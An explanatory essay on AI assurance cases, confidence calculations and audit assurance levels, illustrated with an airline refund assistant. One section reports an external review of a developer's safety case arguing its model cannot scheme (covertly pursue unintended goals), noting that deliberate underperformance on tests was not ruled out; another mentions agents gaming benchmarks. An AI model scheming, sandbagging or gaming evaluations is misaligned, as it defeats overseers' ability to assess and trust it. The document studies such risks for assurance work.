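Suppose the airline wants to claim that at most 1% of next month's refund replies will misstate the policy in force. This is the top claim of its case. Three subclaims support it, each with its own evidence:

| Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| At most 1% of last month's replies misstated the policy | An employee found no errors in 300 random replies |
| The employee judged the replies correctly | A supervisor marked 50 of them again and agreed every time |
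| The model, the policy and the mix of questions will stay the same | The airline and the model's provider plan no changes, and the mix has been stable for a year |

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) distinguish two kinds in *Assurance 2.0*. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak for the claim, although the claim could still be true. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false.

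Suppose a reviewer finds that the employee used last year's manual, which gives a 90-day deadline, and the airline has since shortened the deadline to 60 days. The supervisor used the same manual, so the supervisor's agreement doesn't help. This is an undercutting defeater, because the sample no longer shows how many replies stated the current deadline correctly.

The reviewer then searches the logs and finds that 700 of last month's 50,000 replies (1.4%) gave the old deadline, so the subclaim about last month is false. The outdated manual also explains why the sample of 300 replies appeared to have no errors. At an error rate of 1.4%, someone checking against the right manual would have had only about a 1.5% chance of finding none.

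*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) makes a similar distinction between the effects of successful challenges to a case. Some defeaters leave a claim "unsupported", as the manual does here, and others make it "false", as the 700 replies do. Either way, the airline has to correct its documents and have someone mark a new sample against the current policy.

### Looking for doubts

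Bloomfield and Rushby designed their method, Assurance 2.0, so that people would look for such problems throughout development. They want reasoning to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". If the subclaims are true, the parent claim must be true in a deductive step but is only likely in an inductive one. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that an inductive step is either fallacious or missing a subclaim, and that the gap may hide a safety flaw.

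The airline's case has a gap of this kind. Even if the model, policy and questions stay the same, the error rate could rise because the search step starts fetching the wrong document. The airline can close the gap with a side-claim, which states a condition that the reasoning depends on. Here, the side-claim would be that the case covers everything that could raise the error rate. Nobody could be certain of that, but stating it gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge.

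Evidence also has to distinguish a true claim from a false one. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measures from a branch of philosophy called confirmation theory, such as this one:

(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C))

P(E | C) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence for the claim, close to 0 for evidence that is about as likely either way, and negative for evidence against the claim.

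Suppose the airline only has to decide whether its assistant's error rate is 0.1% or 2%. A sample of 20 replies has a 98% chance of containing no errors if the rate is 0.1% and a 67% chance if it is 2%, so an error-free sample of that size scores only 0.19 as evidence for the lower rate. For 300 replies, the chances are 74% and 0.2%, and an error-free sample scores 0.99.

In most cases Bloomfield and Rushby would ask the question without calculating a score. Their example, which has the same flaw as the airline's outdated manual, is a test oracle that engineers had checked extensively, but only against the previous version of a system. The requirements had changed slightly since then, and the old checks could not show whether the oracle handled the changed ones correctly. They conclude that the evidence is worthless unless the engineers learn more about the oracle or the changes.

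The search for doubts can stop when the case is indefeasible, meaning that belief in the system's safety is so well justified that no foreseeable new information would overturn it. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, takes this standard from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, because certainty about safety would require omniscience. Some doubts may remain, provided that people have examined them and are confident that they would not change the decision.

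When developers investigate a doubt, they may confirm it and change the system, or refute it, sometimes by finding a defeater for the defeater. If they confirm it but consider the flaw insignificant, they can accept it as a residual doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the rationale, assumptions and severity of each defeater, especially when someone dismisses one. Suppose the airline ignores doubts about replies in Korean because it has few Korean customers. If the record states that assumption, whoever plans a route to Seoul will know to reopen the question.

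Developers tend to look for evidence that their system works, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. That team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater.

### Can a case about an opaque model be indefeasible?

A language model can hardly meet the standard of indefeasibility, which requires a near-complete understanding of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for AI.

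An external review of Google DeepMind's published safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates the difficulty. DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and some awareness of its own situation. It cited tests as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

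Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months examining the safety case with Assurance 2.0. They found counterexamples to the idea that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, including the CrowdStrike outage and a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. The Knight Capital release sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop an ordinary change, without anyone needing to hide it.

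The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. One reason for the weak support was that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. DeepMind had also listed defeaters itself without estimating the remaining risks or explaining why they were acceptable. Barrett and colleagues conclude that tests of a model's behaviour cannot on their own justify such a high-stakes deployment decision.

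Bloomfield helped create the standard that the reviewers applied, so the review does not independently test whether that standard is reasonable. The reviewers also worked mainly from public documents and could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital examples are still strong objections, because they contradict a premise of the argument.

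The airline's claim that at most 1% of last month's replies were wrong can come close to being indefeasible, because random sampling works as well for an opaque system as for a transparent one. A claim about next month is open to more doubts, and any determined reviewer could defeat a claim that the assistant will never seriously mislead a customer.

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) take a dependability perspective and urge people to assure "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". The airline's top claim could then cover its whole refund service, not just the model.

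### Is reliability enough without understanding?

Some philosophers consider the demand for understanding too strict. According to reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't explain the process. People were justified in trusting their eyes long before anyone understood the retina. In 2018 the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations and called it computational reliabilism. Later work extended it to medical AI.

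In their view, people can be justified in believing the output of a system that nobody can follow step by step if they have grounds for thinking it reliable. Those grounds can include tests against known results, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. An airline could gather all of these for its assistant without examining the model's internal workings.

The grounds are essential for assurance. If the assistant were reliable but nobody had checked, a reliabilist might still call a customer's belief in its reply justified, but the airline would have no evidence of that reliability to show a regulator. The philosophy also doesn't make very low failure rates easier to demonstrate by testing.

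A more awkward objection is that the same reply belongs to many classes, each with its own reliability. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Suppose a bereaved customer writes to the assistant in Korean. With the error rates used earlier, 10% for bereavement questions and 0.5% for all others, the airline could describe the reliability of its reply in several ways:

| Class of replies | Share that are right |
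|---|---|
| All refund replies | 99.3% |
| Replies about bereavement | 90% |
| Replies about bereavement in Korean | Unknown |
| Replies to this exact question, from a repeatable model | 0% or 100% |

All four rows can be true at once. Reliabilism doesn't determine which one should be used to judge whether the customer is justified in believing the reply, and an airline that wanted to look good would quote 99.3%.

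The airline can reduce this freedom by choosing the classes before seeing any results, and by quoting the figure for the narrowest class with enough data. But the amount of checking grows quickly. Ten topics in five languages make 50 classes, and checking 300 replies in each would take 750 hours. Customers with unusual questions will still fall into classes too small to measure, so the objection remains for them.

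### Shaw's credentials

Once the airline has results for different classes and from different sources, it needs to record them without mixing them up. Shaw's credentials are designed for this. Each entry has four fields: an attribute, its value, the value's credibility, and the value's provenance (where it came from).

In Shaw's example, a system's latency, the delay before it responds, must be at most 10 milliseconds 90% of the time. A benchmark gives 8 ± 2 milliseconds with high credibility, while observation gives 9 ± 5 milliseconds with low credibility. A person's judgement that some interactions are risky has medium credibility. The developer keeps all the entries, even if they conflict.

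After the airline has corrected its documents, a credential for the refund assistant might look like this:

| Attribute | Value | Credibility | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund replies | At most 1% | Must hold every month | Requirement |
| Wrong refund replies | None in 300, so below 1% with 95% confidence | High | Random sample from the first week of May |
| Wrong refund replies | 2.4% | Low | Live monitoring by a second model, all of May |
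| Wrong bereavement replies | About 10% | Medium | Judgement of an experienced refund agent |

The sample suggests that the airline meets its requirement, but the monitoring suggests otherwise. Averaging the figures would be meaningless because they describe different things. If 2% of questions concern bereavement, the agent's 10% adds only 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate. A random sample of 300 would miss all of those errors about 55% of the time, so the agent's figure and the sample's can both be right.

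The monitoring result could be mostly false alarms, or it could be accurate if something changed after the first week of May. The airline can find out by having an employee mark some of the flagged replies from each week. If it had recorded only a combined score, it would not have known to check these replies.

Shaw doesn't say how to combine the entries. She points to techniques from systematic reviews, which combine studies of varying quality, but doesn't work out how they would apply here. She also doesn't define "high" or "medium" credibility, so two assessors could use the words differently.

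Shaw would also like a "field guide" to methods of assurance that lists what each method costs, the skill it requires, what it covers and how much confidence it provides. Developers could then work out how much confidence their budget would buy, or how much the confidence they need would cost. She presents both the guide and the procedure for selecting methods as open problems. Until someone solves them, credentials are a good way to keep records, but the airline must still decide for itself what to conclude from them.

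Some proposals do include rules for combining results. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* describes software that attaches machine-readable safety claims to datasets and models, then calculates new claims when developers combine them. In one example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on each answer, and a rule that Zhao describes as conservative gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. But if the pair succeeds only when both models do, its real score could be as low as 0.4, because the models might never fail on the same input. As with the airline's filters and reviewers, the result depends on how much the failures overlap.

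### Confidence as a number

The simplest way to calculate confidence in a whole case is to treat confidence as a probability and combine the subclaims' probabilities like the reliabilities of separate modules. If the airline is 95% confident in each of its three subclaims and they are independent, multiplying gives about 86%. Adding the three 5% doubts and subtracting the total from 100% gives a minimum of 85%, even if the subclaims are related. With 20 such subclaims, multiplying gives 36% and the minimum falls to zero.

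Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both calculations, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer do so for general use. The calculations always gave very low confidence in the top claim, and removing a piece of evidence and the subclaims it supported could raise that confidence. Their new method depends on why a claim has several subclaims. If the subclaims cover separate parts of the problem, such as different kinds of question, the method averages the confidence in them. If they offer different kinds of evidence for the same thing, such as testing and automatic code analysis, together they can justify more confidence than any one does alone.

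A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. "50%" could mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. Dempster–Shafer theory separates these situations by letting an assessor leave some of the evidence uncommitted. Suppose an assessor assigns 0.6 to a claim being true, 0.1 to its being false, and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. Then

belief = 0.6

plausibility = 1 − belief in the opposite = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9

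In Dempster–Shafer theory, a claim is plausible to the extent that evidence does not count against it. A claim that nobody has investigated has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1, the highest possible. This differs from the everyday sense, in which an invented refund rule is plausible if it looks right to a reader. Someone who didn't know the difference could easily mistake "plausibility 0.9" for strong support.

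Dempster's rule combines evidence from independent sources by multiplying their assignments, discarding contradictory combinations and scaling up the rest to total 1. If one assessor assigns 0.6 for a claim, 0.1 against and 0.3 uncommitted, and a second assigns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the contradictory combinations total 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.17. Scaling up the remaining 0.83 gives the claim a belief of 0.76 and a plausibility of 0.87.

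The rule can give absurd results when sources disagree strongly. Suppose two employees investigate a wrong reply. One assigns 0.99 to an outdated document and 0.01 to a badly written prompt, and the other assigns 0.99 to a model update and 0.01 to the prompt. The prompt is the only cause both consider possible, so the rule gives it a belief of 1, although both thought it very unlikely. Bloomfield and Rushby note that critics have questioned the rule and that researchers have proposed many alternatives.

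Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, expresses the same assessment as an opinion with three parts that add up to 1: belief 0.6, disbelief 0.1 and uncertainty 0.3. It also uses a base rate, the probability one would assume without any evidence. The expected probability is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.5, that is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75.

An assessor can also derive an opinion from test results. With r right replies and s wrong ones, a common formula is

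belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Six right replies and two wrong ones give a belief of 0.6, a disbelief of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Six hundred right and two hundred wrong, the same proportion, give about 0.748, 0.249 and 0.002. The uncertainty therefore reflects how much testing the assessor has done, but not whether the tests were relevant. An airline with Korean customers could see negligible uncertainty after testing 800 replies in English.

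### Where the calculations go wrong

Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in an assurance case. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related approaches, including Jøsang's, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway changed the inventors' own examples and checked whether the results still made sense. They found counterexamples for nine methods. The publications on the other three had no worked example they could adapt.

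Graydon and Holloway built a counterexample to a Dempster–Shafer method by Ayoub and colleagues by extending the method's original example to a system with 21 hazards. With fairly good evidence that the developers had dealt with each hazard, the method gave the safety claim a score of 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then made the evidence for one hazard very poor, rating it 0.05 sufficient and 0.90 insufficient. The score fell only to 0.765, and the case was still acceptable under the method.

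Next they described 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard. The system and the evidence about its behaviour stayed the same, but the score dropped to 0.079 and the method rejected the case. An airline could cause a similar change by listing "wrong deadline" once instead of separately for each type of fare.

Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence that the methods work in practice. The inventors of one method had compared its results with the judgements of 31 master's students. The inventors of another had surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway argue that those who propose the methods must show that they work, though they do not claim that the underlying theories are wrong. They suggest testing whether different assessors give the same case similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have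 fewer accidents.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these methods use one calculation both to judge whether an argument is sound and to measure its strength. In Assurance 2.0, people first judge whether every step is sound, and calculate confidence only if it is. The hazard with very poor evidence would fail that first check, so no one would calculate a score. This is a good answer, but it means that people make the most important decision by judgement and the number only adds detail.

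Bloomfield and Rushby's reply about dividing hazards differently is weaker. In their example, two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. Splitting the stronger subclaim into ten parts, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call this contrived because arguments usually divide in natural ways and each smaller part would have less evidence, and therefore lower confidence. But people have to choose how to divide a problem, and assessors could easily forget to lower their confidence in the parts.

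Equal weights cause much of the trouble, as Graydon and Holloway also suggest. If the airline weighted each kind of question by its share of the month's questions, splitting one kind into ten would not change the average. However, poor evidence about bereavement questions would then barely affect the result, so the airline would still need to report those questions separately.

Whether numbers help depends on how people use them. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, people interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently, which a number could have prevented. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster in 1986, managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. Graydon and Holloway worry that people will trust precise-looking numbers more than a verbal assessment that is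 just as poorly supported.

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attach little significance to the absolute values and use them mainly to compare arguments or parts of the same argument. This limit is sensible because the methods have had little testing. The airline could use a calculation to help decide whether to check another 300 replies or improve its control of policy documents, but it should not treat a result of 0.9 as sufficient reason to launch the assistant.

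Bloomfield, in slides for the consultancy NCC Group (2024), likewise describes such calculations as a way to explore trade-offs, not to deliver a verdict. An evaluator gives the verdict in a "sentencing statement", which records whether they judge the system adequately safe or unsafe, based on the case and other documents. Other people can then ask that evaluator which doubts remained and why they seemed acceptable.

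## What can auditors report instead of pass or fail?

Most of the airline's customers will never speak to the person who evaluated its assistant. At best they will see a published report, so its wording has to make clear how far they can rely on it. Accountants have dealt with this problem for decades by offering two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited.

### Two ways to word a conclusion

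The annual audit of a large company's accounts provides reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence. The auditors study how the company produces its figures, test its controls, compare a sample of transactions with invoices and contracts, and ask banks to confirm balances. They then give a positive opinion, for instance that the accounts are fair "in all material respects". An error is material if it could change a reader's decision.

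For limited assurance, auditors mostly question staff and look for figures that don't fit together. They investigate further only if something seems wrong. They word their conclusion in the negative, saying that nothing came to their attention that makes them believe the accounts are materially wrong.

An auditor could use either form for the refund assistant. For limited assurance, the auditor might interview the manager of the refund team, read the records of the monthly checks and ask about any jump in complaints. The auditor could then report finding nothing to suggest that more than 1% of May's replies misstated the policy. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would find out which policy was in force, draw a new sample and mark the replies independently. The auditor could then give the opinion that at most 1% of the replies misstated the policy.

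The two conclusions sound alike, but the negative one depends heavily on how much the auditor checked. An auditor who read only 20 replies could easily miss an error rate of 2%. Auditing standards set no percentage for either level of assurance, so readers also need a description of the auditor's work.

The level of assurance is also separate from whether the finding is favorable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that auditors could reach a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

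### Levels of scrutiny for AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, companies whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the best. At higher levels, auditors see more, examine more of the company and accept fewer claims without checking them.

At AAL-1, or "limited assurance", a small team tests one system for a few weeks or months. It can query several versions of the model and switch off some safety filters, but it sees few internal documents and otherwise relies largely on what the company tells it. The team words its conclusion negatively, as is standard in limited-assurance reports, for example that in three weeks of testing "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Brundage and colleagues accept that some other fields would not count such work as an audit.

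AAL-2, "moderate assurance", takes months, and the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, check its safety cases, and interview staff to see whether decisions follow the written policies. They also verify that the model they examined is the one the company has released. The airline would value that check, because a provider can replace a model without telling its customers.

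At AAL-3, "high assurance", the audit lasts for years and the auditors may examine any model, process or decision. They track the company's use of computing power, so that a large secret training run would leave some of that computing power unaccounted for. Someone other than the company has to pay the auditors.

AAL-4, "very high assurance", is for cases where the company may be trying hard to cheat. The auditors inspect hardware, visit without warning and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues base this level partly on the verification of arms control treaties, and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

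| Level | Rough cost | What the auditors still have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's statements are largely true |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | The areas they sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving them |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks |

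In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies because an audit can be right about one part and misleading about the rest. A company might submit its best-behaved public model while its staff use a riskier one with more permissions. Even an audit of the right system can go out of date when someone connects a new tool or relaxes a filter. They therefore also want each conclusion to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

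AALs are less useful for narrow questions because they cover the whole company. The Common Criteria's levels grade how closely an evaluator examines one product, but a higher AAL means both closer scrutiny and a wider scope. The airline might want very close scrutiny of a single claim, such as that its provider never changes the model without notice, but no AAL describes that. Even an AAL-4 audit of the provider would not show how often refund replies are wrong, because that also depends on the airline's own prompt and documents.

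### Grading projects, safeguards and single properties

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that an organisation like the airline could use for its own system. An outside assessor interviews the people who commissioned, designed, built, installed and use the system, as well as people it affects. The assessor also collects data, code and test results, then uses a grid to grade process and outcome separately at each stage of the project, from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

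For example, one row covers whether the team considered how the system would fit into existing work, and another covers whether it does fit. The airline could get a good grade in the first row for consulting its refund agents and a bad grade in the second because the assistant still slows them down.

The assessor combines these grades into one of four ratings:

1. The assessor did not have enough access to evaluate the system.
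2. The system falls short of baseline expectations.
3. The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it follows best practice.
4. The system follows best practice.

Rating 1 is a useful addition to pass and fail because it prevents a company from getting a clean report by refusing to share information. The other three ratings describe how well the system complies with good practice, not how confident the assessor is. One system could get rating 3 after a week of interviews, and another could get the same rating after a year of testing.

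Kim and colleagues tried the scheme on a document-tagging tool at a large private company and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency. They interviewed four people about the tagging tool and seven about the housing tool. The company had already abandoned the tagging tool, and the interviews suggested this was because its leaders had wanted to be seen doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was technically feasible. At the housing agency, a person who used the tool could not find out what effect it had on applicants.

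These findings are useful, but the researchers did not collect data on the tools' performance, so the trials mainly tested the process half of the scheme. They also interviewed six experts, whom they found partly through their own contacts. The experts generally considered the scheme comprehensive and usable, but one could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, and another thought the scheme less applicable to general-purpose AI.

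Srivastava has a narrower proposal that grades one safeguard at a time. The airline's security checklist recorded only whether a safeguard was present. Srivastava's ladder would separate four situations that such an entry can hide:

| Level | What someone has shown about the safeguard |
|---|---|
| L0, Present | It exists |
| L1, Designed | A reviewer has confirmed that the model cannot get around it and that it fails safely |
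| L2, Observed | Tests show that it meets a target set in advance |
| L3, Verified | An independent party has verified the test evidence |

A filter that misses its target stays at L1, no matter how many tests the airline runs. If the airline's own developers did the testing, the filter can reach L2 but not L3. Any safeguard against a severe or irreversible harm has to reach at least L2 before the airline can rely on it. The same applies to human review, so to get credit for having employees check replies, the airline would have to plant some wrong replies in their normal workload and count how many they catch.

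In an invented example from Srivastava, 12 of 40 failures cause harm with a safeguard off, and 1 of 80 does with it on. These rates suggest that the safeguard prevents about 96% of the harm, but both samples are small. If the true rates were at the least favourable ends of their confidence ranges, the safeguard would prevent 59% of the harm, so the test supports a claim of at least that much.

Srivastava also separates the evidence from the decision. A claim can be supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable, and an unresolved claim does not count as safe. The people in charge then decide whether to deploy the system, restrict it, repair it, stop it or pass the decision to someone more senior. All of this is still a proposal, and Srivastava has tried it only on a made-up refund agent.

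Bena, Anisetti and colleagues, in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications*, keep the certificate but limit it to one named property, such as robustness. A certification authority decides what evidence the property requires, and an accredited laboratory collects it. The evidence can come from the model's original training, its adaptation to the task, its responses to prompts, and the finished output.

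Several different solutions to a problem can earn the certificate, so the laboratory's next check depends on which one the model produces. Suppose the laboratory asks a model to write a configuration file that keeps a web service running if one server fails. If the file specifies several fixed copies of the service, the laboratory checks that traffic can reach them all. If the file specifies that copies are added automatically, the laboratory checks that it sets a minimum and maximum number.

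The researchers tested the scheme on three parts of a cloud-security tool. One part used a language model to choose the most relevant security checks from a list. To measure its "resilience to order bias", they gave the model the same list in two orders and compared its choices. A bias of 0 means the choices were identical, and 1 means they had nothing in common. The average bias for four open models, all now out of date, ranged from 0.52 to 0.76.

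The authority can set a maximum bias for the certificate, but it doesn't have to. In one example without a maximum, a version built on a Mistral model receives a certificate for resilience to order bias with a score of 0.64, meaning that almost two-thirds of its choices changed with the order of the list. The certificate includes the score, but a buyer who read only the title would be badly misled.

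If the provider of a commercial model keeps its training secret, Bena and colleagues would leave training out of the assessment or judge it from whatever documents are available.

| Scheme | What it grades | Evidence | Access needed | How far tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assurance Levels (Brundage and colleagues) | Confidence in an audit of an AI company | Tests, documents and interviews, with continuous monitoring at higher levels | From queries to the model up to everything in the company | Early trials of AAL-1 by January 2026 |
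| Four ratings (Kim and colleagues) | An AI project's compliance with good practice | Interviews, data, code and test results | Staff and internal records | Two trials without performance data |
| Safeguard ladder (Srivastava) | One safeguard | Design review, measurements and independent verification | The safeguard's design and a way to test it | Invented example only |
| Certification (Bena and colleagues) | One named property of an application | Tests and inspections, from training to output | The application, and training records if available | Three parts of one tool |

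The schemes grade different things, so they can complement one another, but a grade from one cannot be converted into a grade from another. An airline could commission a certificate for the accuracy of its refund amounts, grade its payment limit on the ladder and ask its model provider for an AAL-2 report.

### Why not use a benchmark score?

All these schemes take more work than reading a score from a league table, but the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group that studies AI security, argues that no such score can measure whether an AI system is secure. Its co-founder Gary McGraw told Fortune (2026) that today's benchmarks tend to measure how well AI performs security tasks, not how secure the AI itself is. A model could excel at finding flaws in other software and still follow a malicious instruction hidden in a customer's message.

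The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning also distrusts benchmarks in general. In its announcement of *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), it objects that models may have seen published questions during training and that the tests measure narrow skills. It cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, in which researchers could exploit eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents to get nearly perfect scores without completing a single task.

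The institute recommends following the example of software security. According to the report's summary, reproduced in *On AI Security* (Schneier, 2026), engineers first attacked finished programs from the outside, then examined code and design, and eventually turned to standards based on process. One such standard, the Building Security In Maturity Model, records what companies do to make their software secure. The institute thinks a similar approach will probably work for AI. In the meantime, it wants developers to clean up the data their models learn from and to manage risk with "good assurance processes".

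The summary's claim that benchmarks don't work at all for measuring AI capabilities is too strong. The Berkeley result shows only that someone can cheat on those eight tests, and auditors can reduce the problem by keeping their questions private, as Brundage and colleagues propose even for AAL-1. The argument about security is more convincing. Attackers look for whatever the test left out, so a model that resists every known attack may still fail against a new one.

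A sound process can still produce wrong answers. The airline checked its refund replies by taking a random sample and having a second person mark it again, but both markers were using last year's manual. An assessor who looked only at the steps would probably have approved the check.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they assume, without showing, that better processes lead to better systems. Srivastava warns that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. Aviation also relies on prescribed processes for its software, but it has decades of accident records to show that they work, and AI developers don't have comparable evidence yet. Kim and colleagues suggest comparing teams that use their framework with teams that don't, and tracking the results over time.

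For ordinary refund errors, then, the airline should insist on a count of mistakes in a sample, even if the process is good. Process matters more for deliberate attacks, which such a sample would mostly miss, but the airline can't tell from the process how much risk remains.

### Trust in the people behind the system

A customer asking about a refund can't examine any of this evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby use Schneier's distinction between interpersonal and social trust to explain what the customer might reasonably rely on. If you give a letter to a friend to post, you rely on interpersonal trust, because you know the friend. Giving it to the postal service relies on social trust, because you don't know the employees but rules and laws constrain what they do with it.

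Chatbots write like people, which encourages users to place interpersonal trust in them. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this trust inappropriate and risky because nobody can predict when the training that makes a model seem considerate will fail. They would give an AI system only the social trust that people give well-engineered technology.

They interpret the rules behind social trust as a contract. For the refund assistant, the contract might be that every reply states the policy in force. A breach could cost the customer money, which makes it a hazard in the engineering sense. Showing that the airline will keep the contract is therefore ordinary assurance work. The airline still needs evidence, and social trust gives it a reason to collect some. In Moffatt's case, the tribunal enforced the rules by making the airline pay.

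A contract for a general-purpose model is harder to write and enforce, because the right behaviour depends on the situation. Someone who asks the model to rewrite an essay might be improving their English or hiding plagiarism, and a program enforcing the contract may be unable to tell which.

Bloomfield and Rushby also consider reputation ratings, like those that buyers give eBay sellers and passengers give Uber drivers. Developers could design an AI system to adjust its behaviour to protect its rating. People would first need a way to identify which system had produced an output. Raters might also conspire to reward harmful behaviour, so institutions like credit-reporting agencies might have to manage the ratings.

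Customers who don't realise that the assistant's refund advice was wrong could still give the assistant a good rating for its politeness. An auditor's random sample can include that advice.

Auditors need rules and consequences, especially when the company they examine is paying them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to AI companies and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

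### The audits companies have agreed to

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post). They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date.

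These commitments implement an accord the companies signed at the White House in September. President Trump called its standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The standards are not legally binding, and Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

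The published commitments don't define a level of assurance either. A company could satisfy their wording by hiring a firm to test one model for three weeks or to examine the whole organisation for several years.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Requiring audits to be annual and independent doesn't settle how much the auditors will have to examine, because an audit that meets both conditions can provide either limited or reasonable assurance. When the first reports appear, readers should check how long the auditors worked, what they could see and which of the company's statements they accepted without checking.
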